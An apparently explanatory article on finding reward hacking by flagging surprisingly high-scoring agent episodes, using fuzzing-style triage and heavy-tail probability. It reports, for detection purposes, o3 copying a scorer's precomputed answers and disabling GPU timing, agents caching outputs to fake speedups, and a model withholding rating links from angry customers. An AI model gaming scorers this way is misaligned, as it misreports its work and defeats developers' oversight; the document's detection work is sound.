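# Using unexpectedly high rewards to find and sort specification gaming

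## What a surprising reward gain is, and how software testers sort failures

Specification gaming is behaviour that satisfies an objective as written but defeats its purpose. It can occur wherever a program scores an AI system's work, and an oddly high score is often the first sign of it. METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do on their own, found a clear case while testing o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025. In one task, o3 had to write a fast routine for a graphics processor (GPU) that would compute the running totals of a list of numbers. A scoring program computed the correct totals itself, ran o3's routine, compared the two answers and timed the run.

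The routine that o3 wrote, partly reproduced in METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, searched back through the chain of running functions for the totals the scorer had already computed, and returned those instead of doing any of the arithmetic. It also switched off the command that makes the timer wait for the GPU to finish. The answer was correct and the measured time was close to zero. Misunderstanding is a poor explanation for this kind of behavior, because o3 answered "no" all ten times METR asked whether one such plan adhered to the user's intention.

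That run is suspicious even before anyone reads the code, because no GPU can compute anything in almost no time. This suggests looking for exploits in general by predicting what each attempt should score and inspecting the ones that score far above the prediction.

### Scores and purposes

An episode is one complete attempt by an agent at a task, with its actions and its final score; other names for it are rollout, run and trajectory. The total reward an episode receives is its return. That reward comes from something a designer could actually compute, such as a unit test, a stopwatch or another model's grade, and so it is a proxy reward. The true reward is the quality the designer wanted the proxy to measure. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, call the difference between them the proxy gap. With $R$ for the proxy return and $R^{*}$ for the true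 one,

$$\Delta = R^{*} - R.$$

For o3's routine $R$ was near the top of the scale and $R^{*}$ was about nothing, so the gap was large and negative.

*When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026) traces the name "specification gaming" to Krakovna and colleagues in 2020, and the first formal definition of reward hacking to Skalse and colleagues in 2022. On Skalse's definition, a proxy is unhackable only if raising the expected proxy reward can never lower the expected true reward. This definition applies to a pair of reward functions, but sorting episodes requires a test for a single action. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) say an action games the specification if developers or users did not intend it and the evaluation function scores it highly.

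"Reward hacking" can mean exploiting a reward during training or, more broadly, exploiting any evaluation function. o3 received no reward from METR's tests, so its behaviour there counts only in the broad sense. METR uses that sense because it thinks training probably taught o3 the habit. The broad sense also suits a search over scored episodes, whether they come from training or evaluation. "Exploit" is a narrower term for one particular fault in a task or scorer, together with the way an agent uses it. The o3 episode contains two exploits, the copied answer and the disabled timer.

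Failed attempts are borderline cases. On one programming task, METR saw agents write code to read an answer file that did not exist. METR counted this as reward hacking, though it fails the two-part test above because it scored nothing. A search by score cannot find such attempts, so its apparent success depends partly on whether they count as reward hacking.

### The residual

The true reward is unobserved, which means nobody can compute the proxy gap for an ordinary episode. What is available is the return $R$ and a forecast of it, $\hat{R}$, that does not depend on the episode's own score. The residual is the difference, usually divided by the typical spread $s$ of such differences:

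$$r = \frac{R - \hat{R}}{s}.$$

Suppose episodes of a task usually score within about 10 points of a forecast of 40. An episode that scores 75 is 35 points above the forecast, which divided by 10 gives a residual of 3.5. A surprising gain is an episode whose residual exceeds a threshold chosen in advance.

A little algebra shows what the number mixes together. The forecast carries its own implicit guess about the true reward, $\hat{R}^{*}$, and about the gap, $\hat{\Delta}$, so that

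$$R - \hat{R} = (R^{*} - \hat{R}^{*}) + (\hat{\Delta} - \Delta).$$

The first bracket is honest work that went better than expected. The second is scoring error beyond what the forecast already allowed for. A large residual can come from either, and we can't tell which from the residual alone. An exploit can also go unnoticed if earlier attempts used the same trick, because the forecast then already includes its effect, the second bracket shrinks to zero and the episode looks ordinary.

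Pass/fail tasks limit the residual in another way. If the forecast gives a probability $p$ of passing, the natural spread is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, and a pass has a residual of $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$. That is almost 10 when $p$ is 1% but only 1 when $p$ is 50%, so a pass can look surprising only on a task the agent was expected to fail.

### Where the prediction comes from

Some training runs already produce a forecast. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, trains a second network alongside the agent, called a learned value function or critic, to estimate the return that will follow from a given point. The critic needs a lot of memory. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes it as comparable in size to the agent's own model, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) estimates that a separate critic doubles the 140 gigabytes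 that a 70-billion-parameter model takes. According to the guide, a critic's estimates are also noisy early in training, when it has seen few samples. Later, because the critic learns from whatever returns the agent gets, its estimates rise to match the high score of any exploit that recurs, so an exploit is best caught in its first few appearances.

Forecasting may soon take less compute. *V0* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a predictor that reads a model's results on earlier tasks and estimates the model's chance of solving a new one, without retraining the predictor. It was tested on three small language models in training, and scored on how well it ranked solved tasks above failed ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. During the first pass through the data it scored 0.88 to 0.89, against 0.64 to 0.73 for an ordinary critic. Over the whole of training the lead narrowed,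 in one case to less than 0.01. The method predicts only success or failure, so the limit on pass/fail tasks applies to it too.

Many labs have dropped the critic in favour of a group mean. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) has the agent attempt the same task several times and compares each attempt with the average of its group. *ClawGym II* (2026) applies the rule to whole agent episodes:

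$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma + \varepsilon},$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's returns and $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Apart from that constant, this is the residual. Any lab that trains with GRPO therefore computes one for every episode already, and pays for it in extra attempts; Zhang and colleagues note that the average needs extensive sampling to be stable.

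The group mean has two weaknesses as an alarm, though. First, if one attempt out of $G$ beats the others and the others tie, its residual is $\sqrt{G-1}$ standard deviations, however large the win. In a group of eight that is 2.65, so an alarm set at three standard deviations would never sound, and an attempt that barely beats the other seven gets the same score as one that beats them a thousandfold. Dividing by a spread taken from earlier groups would remove this limit, but it would not fix the second weakness, which is that the alarm misses an exploit that every attempt shares. When all returns in a group are equal, the formula without its small constant becomes zero over zero, as *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) points out, and with the constant it gives zero. Shared exploits do occur in practice, as METR found reward hacking in every o3 run it generated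 on one of its tasks.

Outside training, earlier models' scores can serve. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, fitted a single curve to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Each model $m$ has a capability $C_m$, each benchmark $b$ has a difficulty $D_b$ and a slope $\alpha_b$, and the predicted score is

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)\big),$$

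with $\sigma$ now standing for the S-shaped logistic function, which runs from 0 to 1. The fit takes seconds. On benchmarks with more than 25 scores it explains 71% of the variation on average, and on those with more than 40 it explains 81%. This works for public benchmarks with a long record and hardly at all for a lab's private training tasks. It also predicts a model's average over a benchmark, so it can cast doubt on a headline result without picking out an episode. One of its misses is a useful warning. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored above its forecast on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs, and Ho and colleagues took this as weak evidence that Anthropic optimises its models for code. That would be a positive residual with nothing wrong behind it.

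Human scores cost the most per task. For RE-Bench, METR's set of open-ended AI research problems, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) bases its success threshold on the scores of people who spent about eight hours on each problem and were told to score as high as they could. They could use AI tools, which may have raised their scores. The advantage of human scores is that exploits rarely inflate them. Although METR pays its human testers more for better scores, it knows of only one who cheated the way the models do. But as agents overtake people at a task, beating the human score is no longer surprising.

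A physical ceiling is the firmest forecast, where there is one. Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026), in *SOL-ExecBench*, a benchmark from the chip maker NVIDIA, compute the shortest time in which a given GPU could possibly finish a job:

$$T_{\text{SOL}} = \max\left(\frac{\text{arithmetic operations}}{\text{peak operations per second}},\ \frac{\text{bytes moved}}{\text{memory bandwidth}}\right).$$

For one sample routine the limit is 0.06 milliseconds. They treat any faster run as an "audit signal" and check both the submission for reward hacking and the limit for mistakes. The limit can be wrong because their tool uses the shapes of the data but not the values, so a routine that legitimately takes advantage of repeated numbers could beat it. In trials of an automated optimiser, they flagged 14.5% of submissions for reward hacking. That figure reflects code checks and a language model judge as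 well as timing, so it does not measure what the limit alone would catch. The limit does not catch an exploit that makes a slow routine appear faster but keeps its measured time above 0.06 milliseconds.

The o3 routine would have exceeded the speed limit immediately, and so would some of its successors. *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (2026) reports agents that did the computation once, stored the output and returned it on every later timed run, which produced implausibly large speedups. Few tasks have such a speed limit, but a designer can sometimes build an equivalent. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues gave models programming problems in which one of the tests required a wrong answer. No honest solution can pass every test, so a model that gets a perfect score must have gamed them.

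### What testers do with a pile of crashes

Suppose a threshold on the residual flags ten thousand episodes in a week. Software testers face a similar situation in fuzzing, which means running a program on a large number of generated inputs, often malformed ones, and keeping those that make it fail. To fuzz an image viewer, a tester takes some ordinary picture files, uses a tool to corrupt random bytes in them, and opens the results over and over. *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing* (Manès, Han and colleagues, 2018) calls the rule that recognises a failure the bug oracle. The usual oracle is crude and keeps any input that makes the operating system kill the program, for instance for accessing memory it had no right to.

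The number of crashing inputs grows much faster than the number of faults. *FirmReBugger* (Duong, Chesser and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the built-in software of a heat press. The program reads a number from an attached device and uses it, without checking it, as the length of a block of data. If the number is too big, the data overwrites the variables next to it in memory. Which variables are corrupted depends on the input, and the program may run for a while before it uses one of them and crashes, so a single missing check causes crashes in many parts of the code. *GPTrace* (Herter, Ahlrichs and colleagues, 2025) used a collection of more than 300,000 crashing inputs from 14 programs. These came from 50 bugs, or about 6,000 inputs per bug.

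Besides wasting time, so many crashes can hide other bugs. Duong and colleagues found a bug in the software of a radio-controlled door lock that earlier researchers had missed, and they blame the roughly 1,600 crashes caused by another, easily triggered bug. The teams behind five other fuzzers had also tested the software and missed it.

Software testers sort failures through triage, which Manès and colleagues divide into removing duplicates, setting priorities and shrinking each failing input to the part that matters. Working systems add further steps. For example, ClusterFuzz, Google's fuzzing service, finds a crash, removes duplicates, minimises the input, searches past versions for the change that introduced the fault, and files a report. Arya (2019) says in *ClusterFuzz Fuzzing At Google Scale* that the service automates everything except writing the fuzzers and fixing the bugs. According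 to Google's documentation, after a developer commits a fix, the service checks that it works and closes the report.

To apply the routine to episodes, we treat the agent as the fuzzer, since it generates the attempts. The task and its scorer together are the program under test, so repairs should be made to them.

| Step | Crashing inputs | Surprisingly high-scoring episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm | Check that the program is at fault and not the test set-up | Decide whether the agent did what the designer wanted |
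| Bucket | Group inputs that trigger the same bug | Group episodes that use the same exploit |
| Minimise | Cut the input to what still causes the crash | Cut the episode to the actions that still earn the reward |
| Rank | Put the bugs an attacker could use first | Put the exploits that do most damage to training or results first |
| Fix | Correct the program | Correct the task or the scorer |
| Retest | Run the saved input on the new version | Score the saved episode again with the repaired scorer |

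Duplicates should be at least as common among episodes as in fuzzing, because reinforcement learning, unlike fuzzing, strengthens whatever earned a high return. An exploit that works once in training becomes more likely on the next attempt.

Even in software testing, sorting failures still takes a good deal of human work. *SoK* (2026), a review of how bugs in the core of an operating system are found and fixed, describes duplicate removal as automated but imperfect, because it can hide a bug by wrongly merging reports or waste effort by wrongly splitting them. Experts still have to find the root cause before any later step can begin. Duong and colleagues put this work at 30 minutes to four hours per bug.

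### A crash is a failure, a high score usually is not

The comparison is weakest at the confirming step. Nobody wants a program to crash, so a crash is a failure by definition, and the tester can go straight to asking which failure it is. A high score, however, is what the designer hoped for, and most of the time it probably means that the agent has improved. Treating every surprising gain as a fault would therefore mislabel real improvements.

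Crashes do need some checking. *Automatic, Expressive, and Scalable Fuzzing with Stitching* (2026) finds that many are false positives, where the test called the program in a way its rules forbid. Duong and colleagues describe a similar problem with simulated hardware, which can feed a program values that the real device would never send. But in both cases, whether the failure could happen in proper use is a definite question, and a tester can usually settle it by looking at the input.

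Sorting an episode means deciding whether the designer would have approved of it, and the operating system gives no signal for that. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) shows that even a simple version of this judgment takes several checks. Its agents write code for a test suite with three known loopholes, and a pass "is ambiguous" because the code may solve the task or exploit the evaluator. The study confirms a hack only when the code contains a known trick, passes the evaluator with the loopholes and fails a stricter one. It combines these checks because a trick may sit unused beside a correct solution, and the stricter evaluator may reject code for unrelated reasons. The rule is sound for an experiment, but ordinary use would require a list of the exploits and a better scorer, and anyone who had both would have less need of the search.

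Without them, a reader has to do the work, and METR says that telling a clever optimisation from a brittle hack often takes specialist knowledge of the task. The o3 routine was easy to judge because its comments explained the trick. A GPU routine that runs four times faster than expected through some unfamiliar use of memory could take an expert an afternoon to assess, and it might turn out to be excellent work.

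How much of that reading a search requires depends on its precision, the share of flagged episodes that contain a real exploit. If half of them do, the reading is well worth doing, but if only one in five hundred does, people will soon stop. Recall, the share of real exploits that get flagged, is harder to measure because nobody sees the exploits the search misses. Fuzzing has the same problem, since a memory error that happens to leave a valid address behind lets the program finish with a wrong result and no crash. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested for a similarly hidden exploit, in which a customer-service model withholds its rating link from angry customers more often than from friendly ones. Each conversation looks normal by itself, so the gaming is visible only when the two rates are compared. Judging how common such exploits are relative to the o3 kind requires the documented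 cases and the controlled tests.

Software testers use bucketing and minimising to sort crashes, which leave a record of where the program stopped and usually happen again with the same input. A high-scoring episode leaves a long transcript and a number, and the agent may do something else if it tries the task again. Only experiments can show whether bucketing and minimising also work on episodes.

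## What probability theory says about extreme scores

A large residual can come from good work or from scoring error, so searching the episodes with large residuals is worthwhile only if errors cause a fair share of them. That share depends mostly on how quickly good work and scoring errors each become rarer as their effect on the score grows.

### True value plus error

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write a score as

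$$U = V + X,$$

where $V$ is the true value and $X$ is the scorer's error. (In the earlier notation $U$ is $R$, $V$ is $R^{*}$, and $X$ is the proxy gap with its sign reversed.) Their title refers to Goodhart's law, the maxim that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. They keep only the episodes that score at least $t$, and ask what happens to the average true value, $E[V \mid X+V \ge t]$, as $t$ rises.

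The answer depends on the tail of the error, meaning the chance $P(X > x)$ that it exceeds a large number $x$. A normal distribution has a light tail, which shrinks faster and faster as $x$ grows. A heavy tail shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve. Wealth and stock market losses are the usual examples of heavy tails.

Theorem 5 covers heavy-tailed error. It assumes that $V$ and $X$ are independent, that $V$ has a finite mean, and that $X$ is subexponential, a slightly stronger condition than being heavy-tailed. When two independent subexponential errors add up to something enormous, one of them almost always did it alone. The tail of $V$ must also be much thinner than the tail of $X$, so that for some $p > 1$

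$$\lim_{t\to\infty}\frac{t^{p}\,P(V>t)}{P(X>t)} = 0.$$

Then

$$\lim_{t\to\infty} E[V \mid X+V \ge t] = E[V].$$

In other words, the very highest scorers are on average no better than episodes picked at random.

Theorem 6 covers light-tailed error, where $P(X>t+1)/P(X>t)$ goes to zero as $t$ rises. If the true value $V$ is independent of the error $X$ and has a finite mean but no upper limit, then the average true value of those scoring above $t$ grows without bound as $t$ rises.

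To see why the two cases differ, suppose the bar is 10. An ordinary episode with $V=0$ needs an error above 10 to clear it, while a better one with $V=1$ needs an error above 9. If errors are standard normal, an error above 9 is about 15,000 times as likely as one above 10, so the bar selects strongly for good work. If errors instead follow a Student t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, a bell-shaped curve whose tail probability falls only as the inverse cube of the distance from the center, an error above 9 is only 1.4 times as likely as one above 10. With the bar at 100, the better episode is only about 3% more likely to clear it.

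The proof of Theorem 5 makes this precise using a window around zero that widens slowly as the bar rises. Within the window, the tail of $X$ is so flat that clearing the bar is about equally likely for every value of $V$. Outside it, either $V$ is very negative, or $V$ and $X$ are both fairly large, or $V$ reaches the bar with little contribution from $X$. All three cases are too improbable to matter.

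With $V$ itself standard normal, the expected true value behind a given score comes out as follows.

| Score $U$ | Expected $V$, normal error | Expected $V$, Student t error |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.4 |
| 20 | 10 | 0.2 |

With the heavy-tailed error, a score of 3 is better news than a score of 20.

Kwa and colleagues were worried about heavy-tailed error in training, but it helps someone looking for exploits, because the highest scores are then nearly all error and reading them turns up faults. With normal error, about half of each high score is real quality, so a reader would find few clear-cut exploits. The sum is symmetric in $V$ and $X$, so Theorem 5 also holds with the two swapped. If honest quality has a much heavier tail than error, the top scores are nearly all honest and the search mainly finds good work.

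Some scorers have heavy-tailed errors by construction. Take a speedup, which is a baseline time $b$ divided by a measured time $T$. If a fault in the timer lets $T$ land anywhere near zero, with probability density $f(0)$ there, then

$$P\!\left(\frac{b}{T} > u\right) = P\!\left(T < \frac{b}{u}\right) \approx \frac{b\,f(0)}{u},$$

which is a very heavy tail. Taking the logarithm of the speedup would thin it out. Kwa and colleagues point out that such rescaling can do harm where the extremes are real, because a trading agent with capped rewards has no reason to care about huge gains or losses.

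Rescaling scores matters little for a search if it preserves their order, because the same episodes stay at the top of a given task. Training, however, responds to the size of a reward as well as its rank. In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on a reward raised to powers as high as 10, with its sign and order preserved. They used a KL penalty, the standard penalty for straying from the original model. With the stretched rewards, quality as judged by a stronger reward model rose at first and then collapsed.

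### When error depends on quality

Both theorems require $V$ and $X$ to be independent, an assumption that Kwa and colleagues say "seems to be violated in practice". They give an example in which $V$ is standard normal and the scorer's error is normal with variance 4 when $V$ lies between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. The error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of quality. A score of 10 requires either true quality ten standard deviations above the mean or ordinary quality plus an error of about five standard deviations. The first is vastly less likely, so nearly every extreme score belongs to ordinary work.

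Kwa and colleagues say that the true value in this example approaches 0. The calculation instead gives a limit of 1, because among ordinary episodes, those with $V$ close to 1 need the smallest error to reach an extreme score. In either case the true value stops rising, whereas under Theorem 6 it would grow forever.

Exploits break independence more directly. When a scorer has a maximum of 1, every episode with full marks has $X = 1 - V$, so the worst work has the largest error. The GPU routine that o3 wrote had a huge error because it did none of the computation. Under the theorems, top scorers may be no better than average, but a set of exploits can easily be worse. In earlier experiments by Gao and colleagues, true quality fell as optimisation pushed the proxy up. Kwa and colleagues suspect that dependence explains this too, even though the reward models that Kwa's group sampled did not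 look heavy-tailed.

### Whether reward scores have heavy tails

That sampling covered two reward models, which are language models trained to grade text. Kwa and colleagues had one, built on Pythia 1.4B, score 30,000 sequences of random tokens. They had the other, Starling 7B-alpha, score 16,000 sequences written by a Llama chat model. Both sets of scores looked roughly normal, but Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. An automated search for token sequences that Starling would overrate reached a score of only 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for ordinary text. All of these scores measure the total, $U$, and a light-tailed total suggests but does not prove that the errors are light-tailed.

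Newer work mostly agrees. Zhang, Li and colleagues describe open reward models as approximately light-tailed on the kind of prompt the models were trained for, so the researchers had to stretch the rewards artificially. *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) examined scores for attempts at competition mathematics questions. The full distributions were lopsided and had several peaks, but the top 20% of each fitted the tail of a normal curve.

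Such measurements are easy to get wrong. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, studied toxicity scores with an index that is zero for an exponential-type tail and positive for a heavy one. With 2,000 prompts, adding noise to a model's inputs seemed to raise the index by 0.28, but with 30,000 prompts the difference was 0.009. Detecting a difference of 0.10 takes at least 1,570 scores above the cut-off, or about 31,400 prompts if the cut-off is the top 5%. The scores also ran from 0 to 1, and on that scale the index was between 0.9 and 1.2, suggesting a very heavy tail. After Zhou stretched the scale to remove its end points, the index fell to about zero. A sample of 16,000 sequences is small by this standard, and Zhou notes that Kwa and colleagues did not test whether their estimates held up at different cut-offs.

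"Heavy tail" can mean something different when a score has a maximum. Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, estimate the tail separately for every prompt and trust the top-scoring answer less when the tail is heavy. Their scores lie between 0 and 1, and by a heavy tail they mean that many answers score near the maximum. This is closer to the scoring in most agent tasks, where the difficulty is that dozens of episodes share the top score.

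Light tails do not guarantee that the top scores are honest, either. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, gave six recent reward models large sets of answers whose correctness was known. On all three combinations of problem set and answering model for which they list averages, correct answers scored higher on average. But the scores of incorrect answers varied more in 16 of the 18 comparisons. If both groups are normal, the highest of $n$ scores lies near $\mu + \sigma\sqrt{2\ln n}$, so the group with the wider spread wins eventually. The best incorrect answer catches up with the best correct one after about $n^{\star}$ attempts, where

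$$\sqrt{2\ln n^{\star}} = \frac{\mu_c-\mu_w}{\sigma_w-\sigma_c},$$

with $c$ standing for correct and $w$ for wrong. Putting in the averages for one reward model on school arithmetic gives an $n^{\star}$ of about 22, which is not many attempts.

In practice, the effect of choosing from more answers varied by problem. With the smallest reward model, on the problems that Yano and colleagues class as reward hacking, the top-scoring answer was right 16% of the time when picked from 32 answers and only 4% of the time when picked from 8,192. Over the same increase, accuracy across all problems rose from 33% to 37%. The same scorer's highest scores can therefore be mostly error on some tasks and mostly sound on others.

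All of this evidence is about models that grade text. We can infer little from it about the unit tests and timers that score agents, so anyone planning a search would have to look at their own residuals.

### How many flagged episodes would be exploits

Suppose an agent completes 100,000 episodes and 100 of them contain an exploit. The residuals of the other episodes are standard normal. The residuals of the exploit episodes are centred on 4, also with a standard deviation of 1. The search flags every episode with a residual above 3.

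An exploit clears the threshold with probability 0.84, so the search flags 84 of them. An honest episode clears it with probability 0.00135, which sounds negligible, but there are 99,900 honest episodes and 135 of them get through. Precision is 84 out of 219, or 38%. The general formula is Bayes' rule,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi s}{\pi s + (1-\pi)q},$$

where $\pi$ is the share of episodes that contain exploits, $s$ is the chance of flagging an exploit (the recall), and $q$ is the chance of flagging an honest episode. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) uses the same rule to show why screening a whole population for a few suspects flags mostly innocent people.

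Precision depends as much on the share $\pi$ as on the quality of the alarm. It rises to 86% if there are 1,000 exploits instead of 100, and falls to 6% if there are 10. Evaluators have measured cheating rates that vary at least this much between models and tasks.

The shape of the honest tail matters even more. If honest residuals follow the Student t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, about 2,880 honest episodes exceed the threshold and precision drops to about 3%. Part of that drop comes from the t distribution's larger standard deviation, but rescaling the distribution to a standard deviation of 1 raises precision only to 11%, far below 38%.

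Someone who finds too many false alarms can raise the threshold and accept lower recall, which works when the residuals are normal but hardly helps when they have the heavy tail.

| Threshold | Exploits flagged, of 100 | Honest flagged, normal | Precision | Honest flagged, Student t | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98 | 2,273 | 4% | 6,959 | 1.4% |
| 3 | 84 | 135 | 38% | 2,880 | 2.8% |
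| 4 | 50 | 3 | 94% | 1,399 | 3.5% |
| 5 | 16 | 0 | over 99% | 769 | 2.0% |

In the heavy-tailed case, precision never gets much above 3.5%. Once the threshold passes about 4, raising it further removes exploits faster than it removes honest surprises. This is Theorem 5 with $V$ and $X$ swapped, so the most extreme scores come from honest work.

Even 2.8% is 28 times the rate of exploits among all episodes. Whether that justifies reading 2,965 transcripts depends on who has to read them. This kind of search finds large exploits, such as a broken timer that reports a thousandfold speedup, much more easily than exploits that add a few points. If the exploits are centred on 10 instead of 4, a threshold of 8 catches 98 of them along with some 200 honest episodes from the heavy tail, for a precision of about 32%.

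### Pass/fail rewards

Many agent tasks have no tail to speak of because the score is simply pass or fail. What matters then is how likely an honest pass was. Let $p$ be the chance that an attempt passes honestly and $h$ the chance that it passes through an exploit. When both are small,

$$P(\text{exploit} \mid \text{pass}) \approx \frac{h}{h+p}.$$

If one attempt in a thousand is an exploit ($h = 0.001$), then on a task the agent honestly passes half the time, about 0.2% of passes are exploits, and reading passes to find them is impractical. With the same scorer and the same rate of cheating, the share rises to 9% when the honest pass rate is $p = 0.01$ and 91% when $p = 0.0001$. The signal therefore comes almost entirely from tasks that people thought the agent had almost no chance of passing. These tasks also leave few passes to read. At $p = 0.0001$, 100,000 attempts produce about 110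 passes, of which about 100 are exploits.

Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, found the same pattern in mathematics, using a checker that sometimes accepts bad solutions. They grouped problems by how many attempts a model needed to get at least one pass and one fail from the checker, then had human experts re-mark a sample of the passes. Where two attempts were enough, 28% of the passes were false, rising to 35% for problems that took three or four attempts and 49% for those that took five to eight. Two language models that re-marked the same solutions also found a rising share, but one put it at about half the human figure and the other at about a quarter, so the results of reviewing flagged episodes also depend on who reviews them. Nobody showed that the model was deliberately exploiting the checker's faults, but the arithmetic is the same whether or not it was.

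*NOVA* (2026) extends the argument to systems that search for new knowledge and keep whatever passes a check. As genuine discoveries get harder to find, false passes make up a growing share of what the system accepts, even if their rate is small and constant. If the system then learns from what it kept, it produces more of the same errors.

The weak point of this reasoning is that $p$ is hard to estimate. If an agent fails all $n$ attempts, the usual rule of thumb puts its largest plausible pass rate at $3/n$, so showing that $p$ is below 0.0001 takes about 30,000 failures in a row. An agent with $h=0.001$ would produce about 30 exploits in that many attempts, and these would count as passes and interrupt the run of failures. Past passes on the same task only give an estimate of $p+h$, so the estimate of $p$ has to come from somewhere else, such as the agent's record on other tasks of similar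 difficulty. Tasks made impossible on purpose, like those of Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues, avoid the problem because $p$ is zero.

### How an exploit stops being surprising

So far the forecast has stood still, but one that keeps learning during training rises to meet any exploit that recurs. A simple running estimate shows how fast this happens. It moves a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards each new return:

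$$\hat{R}_{k+1} = \hat{R}_k + \alpha\,(R_k - \hat{R}_k).$$

If the same exploit earns the same return every time, its residual after $k$ repeats is $(1-\alpha)^k$ times its initial size. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the residual has shrunk by 90% after 22 repeats, but it falls below the alarm threshold much sooner. An exploit that starts 4 spreads above the forecast is 3.6 above it on its second appearance, 3.24 on its third and 2.92 on its fourth, so a threshold of 3 catches only the first three appearances.

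Exploits are usually interspersed with honest episodes. When a fraction $f$ of episodes use the exploit and the rest are honest, the forecast settles at the weighted average of their rewards, and the exploit's reward exceeds that forecast by $1-f$ times the original gap. An exploit used in 1% of episodes keeps 99% of the gap, and one used in 50% keeps half. A rare exploit can remain visible indefinitely, but reinforcement learning tends to make it common if it is profitable.

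Group averages adapt at once, because they contain the episode being judged. In a group of $G$ attempts where $k$ succeed and the rest fail, *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the residual of each success as

$$\sqrt{\frac{G-k}{k}}.$$

In a group of eight attempts, a single exploit among seven failures scores 2.65 standard deviations above the mean. Each exploit's score falls to 1.73 when there are two exploits, 1 when there are four, 0.38 when there are seven and zero when all eight are exploits. The 2.65 also depends on which formula the code uses for the standard deviation. *SPPO* (2026) uses the sample formula, which divides by $G-1$ and lowers the score of a single success in eight to 2.47.

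The same numbers also determine what the agent learns. *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (2026) points out that when a group has a single success, everything the update reinforces comes from that one episode. If the episode is an exploit, its large residual makes the exploit more common, which in turn shrinks the residual.

This shrinkage shows up in real training runs. *The Easy, the Hard, and the Learnable* (2026) found that as accuracy improved under GRPO, the group-based training method, the residuals of most attempts collapsed towards zero while the few remaining failures stood out more and more. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) estimates that 44% of groups of eight provide no signal because every attempt gets the same result, and resampling from logged attempts gives a figure within two percentage points of that. If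 95% of attempts on some task succeed through an exploit and the rest fail, about two in three groups of eight consist entirely of exploits. In the other groups, the occasional attempt without the exploit stands out.

### Freezing the forecast

An exploit stops being surprising because the forecast learns from it, so the obvious remedy is to freeze the forecast. One way is to save the value estimates from early in training. Another is to keep an early copy of the agent, let it attempt each new task, and use its average score as the forecast. Training with a KL penalty already requires such a copy, and Zhang, Li and colleagues also use theirs to recalibrate rewards. With a frozen forecast, an exploit whose surprise score was 4 the first time still has a score of 4 the thousandth time, as long as the early copy did not use the exploit itself.

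The copy's average is only an estimate, though, and its noise adds false alarms. In the example with 100,000 episodes and normal residuals, forecasting from eight attempts raises the number of honest episodes above the threshold from 135 to about 234 and lowers precision from 38% to 26%. If the forecast is as noisy as the scores, precision is about 4%.

If the agent honestly improves by $\delta$ spreads, the residuals for honest work centre on $\delta$ instead of zero, and a threshold of 3 flags a fraction $1-\Phi(3-\delta)$ of them, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. An improvement of one spread produces 2,273 false alarms and a precision below 4%. An improvement of two spreads produces about 15,850 false alarms, and at three the search flags half of all honest work. Because training is meant to improve the agent, every frozen forecast becomes less accurate over time,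 and does so fastest when training goes well.

An independent forecast can track general improvement without being fitted to the episodes it is used to check. It predicts the score on one task from the same agent's current scores on others, as the benchmark curve of Ho and colleagues does for whole models. Broad improvement raises the forecast on every task, so residuals from honest episodes stay centred near zero. A fault in a single scorer doesn't affect the other tasks, so exploiting it raises the score above the forecast. The method would also flag legitimate improvement confined to one task, and it would miss a fault in test software that many tasks share, because the exploit would raise all their scores together.

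The frozen forecast can also be renewed periodically, provided someone first checks recent episodes for exploits, since the new forecast would include any that had become common. A modest sample is enough to catch the common ones. If an exploit accounts for at least a tenth of the high scores on a task, 29 randomly chosen transcripts of those scores have a 95% chance of including it. If it accounts for one in a hundred, the same chance requires 299. Running the frozen forecast alongside an adapting one helps to choose which tasks to sample. When a task's episodes are surprising under the frozen forecast but ordinary under the adapting one, the agent's scores on that task have risen and stayed high. A few dozen transcripts will usually show whether the cause is skill or a widespread exploit.

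## Documented cases, sorted by whether the score would have stood out

Published cases of specification gaming give some idea of how often an exploit lifts a score well above the forecast. Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at Google DeepMind, maintains the best-known list, a public spreadsheet. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) put the number of examples in it at around 60, and a saved copy, *Specification Gaming Examples*, has 62. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 stories about digital evolution, which breeds programs or simulated creatures by copying the best scorers with random changes. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) adds 26 from machine learning more widely.

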